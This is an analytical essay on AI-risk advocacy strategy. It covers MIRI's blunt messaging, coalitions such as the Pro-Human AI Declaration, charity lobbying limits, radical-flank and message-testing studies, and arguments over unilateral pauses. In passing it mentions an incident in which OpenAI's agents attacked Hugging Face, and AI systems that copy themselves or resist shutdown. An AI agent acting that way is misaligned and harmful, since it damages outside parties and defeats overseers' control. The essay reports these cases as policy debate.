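FLI sought supporters who disagreed on nearly every other issue. The signatories of its 2025 statement included clergy, broadcasters and seven former members of the US Congress from both parties, according to FLI's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. In February 2026 FLI began Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign aimed at voters in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Its budget was up to $8 million, which is more than MIRI had expected to spend in all of 2025.

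PauseAI recruited volunteers, and an early tally on its website lists more than 1,000 members, over 15 protests in seven countries and more than 100 other events, such as leafleting sessions and workshops on lobbying. Its organisers argue that politicians already hear good arguments about AI but have no voters who would reward them for acting. They cite a member of the European Parliament who told them that she agreed with them but could not act without public support. One conversation is weak evidence, and a politician may say this to refuse politely, but her statement matches what MIRI believes about elected officials and their constituents.

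In 2023 MIRI turned to policymakers and to groups it thought might influence them, including AI researchers and the general public. Its draft treaty mostly covers inspections, export controls and intelligence work, which officials in defence and foreign ministries know far better than most LessWrong readers do. MIRI was therefore trying to persuade people it had rarely addressed before, with staff recruited largely to write for other audiences.

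### What a charity may do

MIRI's status as a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code also restricts how it can approach legislators. Donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In return, MIRI may not support or oppose candidates for office, and only a limited part of its work can be lobbying, which means trying to influence specific legislation.

A charity can choose to have this limit set in money. It may then spend on lobbying 20% of its first $500,000 of yearly expenditure, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million in total. On the $5.6 million that MIRI expected to spend in 2024, this would give:

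$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $205,000 = $430,000

No more than a quarter of that sum could go towards urging the public to contact their legislators.

Most of what MIRI does is not legally lobbying. A charity may publish research, warn officials about a danger, or testify when a legislative committee invites it in writing. A treaty counts as legislation only once the president's representatives start negotiating it, so MIRI could publish a complete draft agreement without using any of its lobbying allowance. The limit matters when there is a bill to pass, because passing one takes repeated meetings with legislators and pressure from their voters.

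MIRI said in its January 2024 strategy update that its charitable status somewhat limited its policy programmes, and that it worked closely with people at organisations that were freer to advocate. CAIS dealt with the same limit by setting up the CAIS Action Fund, a separate body that can lobby without a fixed limit but whose donors get no tax deduction. Half of the $7.6 million that Tallinn gave CAIS went to the Action Fund. MIRI has instead relied on outside groups, such as ControlAI for the Canadian hearings.

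Groups that are freer to do political work have fewer sources of funding. PauseAI US, for example, told forum readers that, as a political organisation, it could not get money from many of the usual charitable sources. The tax rules therefore give a charity with reserves and a campaign group with activists a practical reason to cooperate, even if they disagree about what a treaty should contain.

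### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Andrea Miotti of ControlAI are part of the broad coalition that has signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026), which contains 33 principles. Its signatories, 908 people and 313 organisations, also include Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI.

In *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, Hardin (2026) reports for FLI that the coalition wrote the text over several workshops and then met in New Orleans to ratify it. Its members included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round included $295,000 from Tallinn for the Institute for Family Studies. This overlap does not show that social conservatives had adopted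 MIRI's plans.

Most of the principles have little to do with MIRI's concerns. The signatories want companies to label AI-generated content, test chatbots for harm to mental health and stop exploiting children's emotional attachments. They oppose AI monopolies and government bailouts, and they want executives to be criminally liable for catastrophic harm. The declaration doesn't call for a limit on computation or a treaty, and it doesn't mention extinction. Yudkowsky refused to sign FLI's pause letter in 2023, partly because he thought it understated the danger.

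One principle repeats the demand of FLI's 2025 statement with two small changes that weaken it. The signatories would prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it "can be done safely and controllably", while the earlier text required agreement that it *will* be. A safe method could meet the new condition even if a careless company might ignore the method. The word "until" also suggests that the ban ends once the conditions are met. The 2025 statement left that open, which is why Soares had been able to sign it.

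Two other principles come closer to MIRI's interests. One calls for an off switch, but only for operators to shut down a system they are running, which is much narrower than MIRI's. The other says that nobody should design AI systems so that they can improve themselves autonomously, copy themselves or resist being shut down. Read literally, this principle would forbid some systems for automating AI research that MIRI's treaty is meant to prevent and FLI's 2025 statement would allow.

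The preamble is the most awkward part of the declaration for MIRI. Its drafters complain of an influential fringe that advocates "altering or replacing humanity itself", and Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies used the launch to denounce a "transhumanist project". Yudkowsky and Soares want to leave alignment to humans with enhanced intelligence, and many of the declaration's religious supporters would surely count such enhancement as altering humanity. Bourgon signed anyway, which suggests that he will join people who oppose a race to superintelligence even if they reject his colleagues' hopes for the future.

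His signature does not commit MIRI to all 33 principles, though a chief executive's signature is stronger evidence of an organisation's position than a researcher's would be. By itself, it is not evidence of coordination with Miotti, still less with Bannon. The workshops are much better evidence of coordination, because people met repeatedly to settle a text, but Hardin does not list who attended. Even some of the organisations limited their support. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the technology arm of America's largest union federation, attached a statement supporting the "spirit" of the principles and their five general headings. The statement added eight demands about workers' rights and did not mention superintelligence.

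## Plain speech or compromise: the dispute over how to persuade

When Bourgon signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, he joined the sort of broad coalition that MIRI had said in 2024 it would leave to others. MIRI's May 2024 communications strategy committed its staff to stating their full view bluntly, regardless of what allies or politicians wanted to hear. Many people who share MIRI's fears think this bluntness is a mistake. The two sides disagree mostly about which approach works, and only a little about honesty. Researchers have tested parts of the question of what works.

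### MIRI's case for bluntness

Gretta Duleba, then MIRI's communications manager, wrote the strategy after several people had advised her to be more diplomatic. They told her to stay within the Overton window and build credibility rather than lose it by seeming strange, but MIRI rejected the advice.

Legislators trade concessions to build coalitions, and Duleba expected this process to weaken any law meant to keep humanity alive until it was useless. She thought legislators would pass strong enough laws "if and only if" they understood that misaligned smarter-than-human AI would kill everyone, including their own children.

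The "only if" is hard to believe. Legislators often vote for strict laws they only partly understand because their voters want them, and MIRI counts on public pressure for that reason. One could plausibly make the weaker claim that a politician who doesn't grasp the danger will give away the parts of a law that matter most.

Duleba also thought MIRI could fill a gap, because other organisations were already building coalitions and, in her view, many of their staff were less candid in public than in private. Outsiders cannot check that, but the field's general caution is well documented. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes the field's long habit of working behind the scenes in AI labs, government and think tanks.

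That gap has since narrowed. PauseAI and ControlAI speak plainly too, and in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares urges everyone else to say what they believe "loudly and often", perhaps especially if they work in AI policy. If they all did, fewer people would do the patient bargaining that MIRI had been content to leave to others.

Another of Duleba's reasons was that audiences are numb to ordinary political talk and can tell when someone is manipulating them. Similarly, Soares argues that listeners pick up on social cues, so a speaker who seems ashamed of a belief encourages them to treat it as shameful. This is sensible advice, but it applies to any message, since a lobbyist can also ask for compulsory safety tests with complete confidence.

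MIRI's best reason for speaking plainly is that it is asking for so much. A worldwide halt would require large sacrifices from governments, and few would make them to prevent biased algorithms or lost jobs. People who fear a smaller danger will reasonably ask for a smaller remedy. So MIRI has to convince somebody of the full danger at some point, though not necessarily in the first conversation.

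MIRI was willing to be blunt even though it expected some people to discount what it said or stop inviting it. It hoped that its reputation for straight talk would outlast these reactions. It did not expect to win over most recognised AI experts, and placed more hope in policy advisers with a background in national security. It also wanted a main spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, whose time and energy were already a bottleneck.

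### The case for moderation

Reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander finds it suspicious that each side, though sincere, also thinks its own message is better public relations. Incrementalists believe that caution keeps them on good terms with universities, companies and governments. MIRI believes that the public is sick of focus-grouped caution and might rise up against AI if someone made the case clearly. People's judgement about tactics isn't worth much without evidence when it agrees so closely with what they already wanted to say.

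Moderates worry first about credibility. A commenter on MIRI's January 2024 strategy update imagined MIRI telling everyone that alignment is very hard, followed by a few years of apparent progress. Whether the progress was real or most people just couldn't tell that it wasn't, the commenter feared that MIRI and its allies would lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to their other warnings. Someone replied that if MIRI turned out to be wrong, people *should* trust it less. That is fair if the progress is real, but MIRI should be more afraid of fake progress, which would cause people to trust it less even though it was right.

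A strong demand can also drive away allies. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 15% might gladly support inspections but hesitate to appear beside people who discuss bombing data centres. And it can leave less time for achievable steps, because advocates who use a meeting with a minister to argue for a worldwide halt have less time to argue for a reporting rule that could pass that year.

Lisa Thiergart dissented on a slightly different point in the same update. She wanted MIRI to hire more empirical researchers and do technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards and the measurements behind them. MIRI's older theoretical research could supply frameworks for this work, which she contrasted with public communication built on philosophical arguments. She hoped to build a research consensus on the risks, and doubted that much regulation would come soon.

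Thiergart was not asking for milder language. A technical argument can be as alarming as a philosophical one, and an official can check its claims. Her doubts about quick regulation have held up, at least on MIRI's main objective, since no government had adopted anything close to a halt by late 2026. This doesn't show that her alternative would have achieved more.

MIRI's staff had not settled the matter either. By spring 2024, Howe reports, Duleba had concluded that their conflicting ideas about audiences were a major obstacle to publishing anything. Senior staff knew the many ways clever technical readers misunderstand MIRI's arguments, while the new writers had taught difficult subjects to ordinary people. Each group doubted the other's approach. MIRI tried some rapid message testing, and Duleba talked at length with people who knew varying amounts about AI, but at the end of the year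 the staff still had hypotheses to test, so MIRI had chosen bluntness mainly on judgement.

### The radical flank effect

Other social movements have faced the choice between plain speech and compromise. Researchers call a movement's most extreme groups its radical flank, and the radical flank effect is their effect on support for the movement's moderates. It is positive if the moderates look reasonable by comparison, and negative if the public blames them for what the radicals do or say.

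*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total. Each participant read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate one, whose description never changed. The researchers separately varied whether the first group's demands and its tactics were radical or moderate.

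In the animal rights experiment, the radical demand was a complete end to eating animals, and the radical tactics included blocking traffic and dousing delivery trucks with blood. In the climate experiment, the radical demand was to stop using all fossil fuels within a year, and the radical tactics included damaging company property and throwing stones at employees' cars. The table gives the average support for the *moderate* group. The figures for demands are simple averages of the published results for each condition.

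| What varied in the first group | Animal rights: moderate version | Animal rights: radical version | Climate: moderate version | Climate: radical version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its tactics | 5.01 | 5.25 | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Its demands | 5.11 | 5.15 | 71.0 | 71.5 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderates by about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments, a small gain that would move an average person from the 50th percentile of support to about the 56th. Radical demands made no significant difference in either experiment. The moderates gained because participants saw them as less radical by contrast and identified with them more.

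In the animal rights experiment, radical demands cut support for the group that made them from 4.46 to 2.53. That loss was eight times as large as the moderates' gain from radical tactics.

MIRI's demands are radical, but its methods are books, talks, testimony and a draft treaty. These results suggest that it will lose support without much helping or harming FLI or the Center for AI Safety. Yudkowsky's passage about airstrikes complicates this prediction. He was describing what states should do, which makes it part of his demand, but readers who took it as a call for violence may have reacted as they would to radical tactics. The hunger strikers and StopAI fit the experiments a little better, although they were far milder than the stone-throwers.

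Simpson and colleagues point out that their design favoured a contrast, since participants read about the two groups in quick succession. The experiments also included no opponents telling people that the groups were really the same. If opponents convinced people of this, the researchers expect that the effect would weaken and might even reverse.

Other studies also generally find that radical protest does little harm to moderates, though their results vary. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, found this link outside the laboratory. *The Radical Flank* reports two experiments with fake newspaper articles about nonviolent, violent and mixed movements. A radical flank raised support for the moderates in one experiment and lowered support for the radicals in the other. Anthropocene Magazine's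 *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, one of 178 Australian students and one of 511 people in Britain, in which disruptive protest hurt the activists' image. The researchers found no evidence that it reduced support for the wider climate movement.

The clearest contrary result is in Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals*, where disruptive animal rights protests worsened people's attitudes to animals and made them less willing to help, at least in the short term. The researchers add that their newer work suggests such backlash fades.

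*They're going too far*, a preregistered experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, found that moderates won more public support when they openly distanced themselves from radicals. FLI or ControlAI could try to protect themselves by doing the same with MIRI. But all three organisations sent witnesses to the same hearings in Canada, and Tegmark called MIRI's book the most important of the decade, so FLI and ControlAI evidently would rather have MIRI as an ally.

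### Tests of messages about AI

Evidence about AI itself is newer and mostly comes from people with a stake in the answer. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

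Trippenbach and colleagues say this is partly because people avoid reminders of their own death, and they give the title of MIRI's book as an example of a message that readers may notice and then dismiss. They add that people underestimate exponential growth and respond poorly to dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They also argue that readers already worried about AI are a poor guide to everyone else, because they are unusually able to engage with a threat to their lives.

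This is the best direct evidence against MIRI's approach, but it has limits. The method only ranks messages against each other, so even the lowest-ranked message could still persuade people. Three messages are also too few to represent a theme reliably. One badly received sentence about an AI therapist lowered the ranking of the whole mental health category, and a single sentence could have done the same to extinction. No respondent heard the extinction argument at any length. The researchers also advocate campaigning on everyday harms.

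The survey also doesn't answer MIRI's point about the size of the measures. Parents who fear that a chatbot will harm their child may demand age limits and lawsuits, which would not stop a training run. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about such harms will make AI politically important and create demand for structural rules. It might, but voters could also be satisfied once the chatbots were safer.

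The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that respondents gave replacement and extinction as top reasons not to develop advanced AI. People who hold that view may still be more likely to call their representative about jobs than about extinction. The institute also reports that 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it was proven safe, which sounds like strong support for the movement's demands.

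That support seems weaker when people are also offered a middle option. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 for its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), and most preferred measures for deploying AI safely to either an outright ban or unregulated deployment. A politician who read both polls would probably choose safety rules.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) offers encouragement to both moderates and MIRI. In July and August 2026, focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women used dials to register their reactions to messages about AI. One story in favour of safety guardrails worked with every group. It began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then described the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and ended with future catastrophes. So people were willing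 to hear about catastrophe after hearing about something that had already happened. In 2024 MIRI had no example like Hugging Face, and it doubted that anyone could demonstrate the most worrying abilities before it was too late. However, focus groups are small, and these people were reacting to a case for guardrails, not for a halt.

The fear that talk of extinction distracts from present harms has the least support. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Even after dramatic warnings, participants remained very concerned about current problems. But the study measured public concern, and the moderates also complain that talk of extinction takes up legislators' limited time.

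Only one of these studies tested MIRI's own message. In March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes, then answered questions from the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and from the audience for 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the anonymous answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. On average, they put the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, at 50.5% before and 56.9% after.

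| Familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers' reaction is what MIRI would hope for. The experts' reaction is less welcome, but it amounts to two people changing their minds. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been more impressed by some of Kestin's counterarguments, such as the claim that a model trained on human writing might be easier to align.

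These people had chosen to attend a talk about a book with "everyone dies" in the title, and half of them already put the risk at about 50% or more, compared with a median of 5% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and some people may have given the answer they thought he wanted. There was no control group, and nobody heard a gentler talk for comparison, so the study shows that a blunt argument can move willing listeners but not that it moves them further than a cautious one would. It also didn't record whether anyone did anything afterwards.

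### Whether the pause letter backfired

FLI's 2023 pause letter is the movement's best-known example of a strong demand apparently doing harm. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz regrets the letter, which he thinks weakened the Center for AI Safety's statement and gave opponents something to mock.

The events of 2023 don't support the claim that the pause letter weakened the statement. Several of the letter's critics signed the statement two months later, as did the heads of labs that had not agreed to pause. Trippenbach and colleagues call the statement apparently the most successful effort of its kind at winning public and media attention. The letter may even have helped by making a sentence with no demands look like the reasonable alternative. That would be a positive radical flank effect, though there is no way to test what would have happened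 without the letter.

If the letter did any damage, it did so later. Mowshowitz thinks many people's views on AI risk have worsened since 2023, but over the same years AI companies invested enormous sums and the United States elected a president who opposes strict regulation. Either could explain the change even if the letter had no effect.

His complaint about mockery is more convincing, although he quotes no examples of opponents using the letter this way. Companies soon passed GPT-4's level and no catastrophe followed, so an opponent could call the letter a false alarm, even though FLI had not predicted a disaster by any date. The one-sentence statement set no threshold for companies to pass. Sriram Krishnan's description of FLI's 2025 statement as a "Stop AI" letter shows how an opponent can present a limited demand as an unlimited one. But Krishnan could do that using the word "prohibition"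 in the 2025 text, without the old letter.

If Mowshowitz is right, being specific is at least as dangerous as being blunt. MIRI's draft treaty includes a limit of 16 chips and rules for attacking data centres, which give opponents far more to quote than FLI's letter did.

Mowshowitz does not want people to keep quiet. He praises Dean Ball for warning about negative polarisation, in which people turn against a cause because they dislike its supporters. But he thinks some opponents are trying to cause this polarisation and will use anything they can to do so, in which case softer language offers less protection than moderates hope. One of his readers was gloomier, writing that the public had been told for some twenty years that everything is an existential crisis, and would ignore this warning too until AI caused real catastrophes.

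### How people received the 2025 book

MIRI's early evidence that the public would accept plain speech was the heavy traffic to Yudkowsky's TIME article, but some of those readers came to laugh at it. Readers' anecdotes about the article are even weaker evidence, because people choose whom to show it to and which reactions to repeat.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was a better test, because people had to pay for it. Little, Brown published it on 16 September 2025, and it was on the *New York Times* bestseller list of 5 October. A place on the list shows that a book sold well compared with others that week, but it doesn't show how many buyers finished the book or agreed with it. *The New Yorker* and *The Guardian* put it among their books of the year.

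Endorsements of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggest that some prominent people would still associate with MIRI despite its bluntness. The book's website quotes Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, who says that the book raises a serious issue that demands attention. She has the national security background that MIRI hoped to find in policy advisers. Bruce Schneier, who had played down the word "extinction" after signing the 2023 statement, calls the book sober and readable. Neither endorsement mentions a halt. Stephen Fry's endorsement, on the publisher's page, is warmer, but publishers select only favorable quotes.

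Some of the readers least impressed by the book already took AI risk seriously. When MIRI appealed for money at the end of 2025, a commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* quoted Clara Collier's review in *Asterisk*, which was critical, though Collier granted that the book was accessible and up to date. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that AI could cause extinction but think the book's title may put most people off. Readers like these, whom MIRI most needs as donors and advocates, agree that there is a danger but doubt MIRI's certainty or the way it expresses it.

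MIRI (2025) built that appeal, which aimed to raise $6 million, around the book. In the discussion, someone answering for MIRI said its next plans would be unlike anything it had tried, so the book and its publicity were the closest thing it had to a track record. They are good evidence that MIRI can get attention. The bills to ban superintelligence came a year later, but they followed months of lobbying by ControlAI and a summer of alarming incidents, so there is no good way to tell how much the book contributed.

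### Whether MIRI follows its own rule

MIRI's leaders have signed several statements much milder than their own views. This is mostly consistent with their strategy of refusing to water anything down, because MIRI promised to say what it believes without ruling out smaller steps. In the same document, it asks governments for an off switch as a "less dramatic request".

On that reading, a signature breaks the rule only if it misleads people about what the signatory thinks. Signing the 2023 sentence on extinction did not break it, because MIRI believed the sentence, which proposed no remedy. Nor did signing FLI's 2025 statement, because Soares published his reservations next to his name. Yudkowsky refused to sign the pause letter and Soares apparently signed it, so they seem to accept the same rule but disagree about how easily a signature misleads.

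The Pro-Human AI Declaration is harder to defend because it leaves out extinction, and few people who see Bourgon's name on it will look up what he really wants. His best defence is that everything it says is true, but the staff of other groups, whom Duleba had criticised for holding back in public, could say the same of their own public statements. MIRI publishes its full view prominently and, by Duleba's account, those groups do not. That difference is real, but it helps less when a reader sees only the declaration.

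MIRI's conduct fits less well with its prediction that governments will act strongly enough only once they accept the whole argument. MIRI hopes that officials who are still unsure about the danger will agree to build an off switch, which would require governments to track the world's AI chips and prepare to shut down an industry. If such officials would agree, partial belief can lead to large measures, and moderates can achieve more than Duleba allowed.

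## Slowing or stopping, and who should stop first

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for regulation to slow the training of new models so that safety measures could catch up, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. People who had been asking for a halt for three years now had to decide whether to support a slowdown. They and their sympathisers were also arguing about whether a company that fears the technology should stop before its rivals do.

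### One company, one country or every major power

A campaigner can ask one company, one country, or all the major powers together to stop. Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic to ask that company to stop. FLI addressed its 2023 pause letter to every lab at once and wanted governments to step in only if the labs failed to act. According to Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, Senator Sanders demanded in August 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta pause, and threatened action in the Senate if they did not. MIRI addresses governments, above all those of the United States and China.

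MIRI's choice follows from its view of the danger. If any superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, a company that stops has removed only one of several possible builders. It can't inspect its competitors or cut off their supply of chips, and some of its researchers may go to work for them. A government can inspect companies at home but not abroad. A commenter on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that a halt by one company or country is not credible without assurances and gives an advantage to the least responsible developers.

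MIRI's drafters thought a Chinese company would need about six months to reach the frontier if the United States stopped alone. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a similar gap of six to seven months, but estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese labs could not follow American ones so closely. Chinese labs train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that American labs have already shown to work, and pick up ideas from blog posts and sometimes from spies. If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would have less to follow. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American companies' computing power, or on their use of AI to automate research, would reduce the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it.

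This is a good reply to people who assume that China would continue at the same speed and overtake the United States. It suggests that the United States could regulate its own companies without waiting for a treaty. But the estimate concerns a slowdown, and a country that stopped altogether would eventually lose any lead. Even 14 months would be far too short if alignment takes decades.

Opponents also doubt that an agreement among all the major powers would hold. Free Beacon argues that American promises of military protection did more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty to keep allies from building nuclear weapons. If so, a halt may depend less on inspections than on what the United States and China can offer or threaten.

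### A game with two developers

A simple game shows why stopping alone can leave a developer worse off. Two equally capable developers, A and B, each decide whether to stop or continue. The table gives invented scores, from 0 to 10, for how good each developer would consider the outcome, counting both safety and its own position. In the ordinary race the winner can enjoy its success, while in the lethal race any superintelligence kills everyone.

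| A's choice | B's choice | Ordinary race: A's score | Ordinary race: B's score | Lethal race: A's score | Lethal race: B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stop | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Stop | Continue | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Continue | Stop | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Continue | Continue | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

In the ordinary race, A does better by continuing whatever B does. It scores 10 instead of 8 if B stops, and 3 instead of 1 if B continues. The same is true of B, so both continue and score 3, though both would prefer the 8 they would get by both stopping. If A stops alone, its score falls from 3 to 1.

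A conditional promise can change this. Suppose A promises to stop for as long as B does and to continue otherwise. B can no longer get 10, because A won't stay stopped while B races. B now gets 8 if it stops and 3 if it races, so it stops.

The promise works only if B believes it. Once B has stopped, A could get 10 by secretly continuing, and B has the same incentive to cheat, so each must be able to check on the other. Suppose B cheats, and A finds out after a fraction *d* of the agreed period and resumes. B's average score is 10*d* + 3(1 − *d*), or 3 + 7*d*, which is more than 8 only if *d* is above 5/7. In a one-year pause, B would have to hide its work for over eight and a half months to gain by cheating. That gives inspectors a fairly long time to catch B, but the calculation assumes that B does not finish a superintelligence first.

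MIRI sees the situation as the lethal race, in which A loses nothing by stopping alone because everyone would have died anyway. But A's stopping achieves nothing unless B stops too. A company that fully accepted this view would have no selfish reason to continue, and MIRI would still want governments to stop B. Most developers evidently think they are in the ordinary race, or something between the two, so MIRI has to argue about the danger before it can argue about tactics.

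### The dispute over unilateral pauses

In autumn 2026 Scott Alexander published a post called "Against SURA", an abbreviation he coined for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". By his definition, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, SURA's supporters believe that companies worried about alignment must stop regardless of what their rivals do. They also believe that worried employees should quit even if they work on safety, and that a worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if other countries carry on. Alexander objected that these people had no plan in case the race continued anyway.

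Alexander does support a negotiated pause. In his March dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, published on Astral Codex Ten, a supporter proposes that the United States and China both stop training new models. The opponent keeps objecting that China would race ahead while America paused. The exasperated supporter says they would gladly debate the real concerns about a joint pause, such as China refusing to agree or secretly breaking its word.

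In "Against SURA", Alexander called a global pause Plan A and grouped the alternatives as Plan C. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks Plan A is best but probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance of survival depends on Plan C. Under Plan C, the companies that care most about alignment get as far ahead as they can. When AI is about to become really dangerous, they pause among themselves and work on making one system safe, then release it just before less careful companies catch up. If the careful companies stop early, or their most worried employees leave, Plan C is left to people who care less. Alexander therefore objects to sacrificing Plan C for a better chance at Plan A, and he doubts that stopping unilaterally would improve that chance.

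His argument depends on how well Plan C would work. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Alexander gave a really good version of it a more than 90% chance of working, though he said he expects a much worse world than that. He put the overall risk of doom at 25%. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to think that anyone would solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. MIRI's view of alignment is closer to Habryka's, and if Plan C is nearly hopeless, people lose little by giving it up.

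Mowshowitz agrees that people working for a global pause should also prepare for it to fail, and considers this Alexander's strongest point. He disputes the claim that people worried about AI had reached a consensus for SURA, arguing that even a weak version is a minority position and the full version is rare. The organised groups' positions mostly support his view. PauseAI wants individual countries to pause immediately but puts most of its hope in a treaty, and MIRI's plan is a treaty from the start. Mowshowitz also thinks that researchers who quit and speak publicly probably help both plans, as long as they don't take the idea to extremes.

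Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, replied on 3 November in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026). He accuses Alexander of attacking a weak version of the idea and says that Alexander admits this deep in the post. In Irving's version, a leading lab announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller experiments on capabilities too. The lab defines the pause to suit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. It offers to adapt the definition later so that others can join. Its researchers move to alignment or products. If the pause does not lead others to stop, the lab resumes training.

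Under the scores for the ordinary race, A risks much less by pausing this way than by stopping for good. Suppose the race lasts a year and A stops for the first three months. If B ignores the pause and A resumes, A averages 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.5, slightly less than the 3 it would get by never stopping. If B joins after three months, A averages 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 8 = 6.25. The pause is then worth trying if B has more than a 13% chance of joining. If A vowed never to resume, it would score 1 without B, and the chance would have to be above 38%. B also has more reason to join a pause that A may end, because B can't count on winning if A is ready to resume.

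These figures assume that A can rejoin the race roughly where it left. If a three-month delay would lose A the race, A would score about 1 either way and would lose just as much under Irving's version. Alexander's fear is more reasonable in that case, and labs only a few months apart may well believe it applies to them.

Irving also rejects the idea that a conditional promise is always easier to get from a company than a pause. To keep such a promise, managers would have to use ambiguous evidence and guesses about their rivals' strategy to judge whether the condition had been met, and companies tend not to act on evidence of that kind. He is probably right, but the same problem arises at the end of his own pause, when the lab has to decide whether enough of its rivals have followed.

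Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects to Plan C on moral grounds. Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder whose gift made FLI wealthy, says he has only medium confidence in his views. He thinks Plan C is equivalent to cruder calls for America to dominate AI, because in both cases a group decides that it is the good side and must therefore race. He prefers a rule he credits to Alexander's own earlier essays, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same.

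The rule fits this case well. If A and B each believe they are the careful company, both will follow Plan C, and neither will build the long lead the plan needs. But one company may really be more careful than another, and in that case the rule doesn't show that the world would be safer after the more careful company stopped.

Alexander's next proposal was closer to a conditional pause. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, he suggests that worried staff stay and organise. If OpenAI told its researchers to build a type of model that was harder to monitor because Anthropic would otherwise do it first, they could ask Anthropic's staff whether they would strike over a similar order. Deals between unions attract less antitrust scrutiny than deals between companies, so employees could make promises that their executives can't. American law protects workers from being fired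 for striking over working conditions, and he argues that the best researchers are too valuable to fire over anything else. The plan would help only with companies where such people work, so it would do little about a Chinese lab or an army.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts and scenarios, thinks a country should begin with something like Irving's pause. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. MIRI would accept the negotiations but not resuming development, since a slow race to superintelligence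 could still kill everyone.

### The calls to pace development

"Pacing" entered the debate through an open letter that employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026. They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. Their one request was that the US government help countries jointly create the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

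The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down. TheZvi notes that the letter avoids the words "pause", "slowdown" and "shutdown" and does not spell out the full threat, so people could sign it even if they disagreed about how great the danger was and when to act. He considers the letter excellent for that reason, though he would have been more explicit about extinction.

MIRI had asked for something similar in 2024, which it called an off switch, and both proposals would need much the same monitoring of chips. MIRI could welcome the letter and still think it inadequate without contradicting itself. But an off switch must be able to stop development completely, and officials could build pacing tools that can only slow it.

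Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* argues more bluntly against settling for preparation. Its author, who had a book about the AI industry coming out, had long made "build a pause button" his main recommendation because nobody seemed able to object to it. He came to think that this was its main attraction, and that people should stop companies from trying to replace human labour altogether. This goes beyond MIRI's argument, since he would object to the industry's aim even if alignment were solved.

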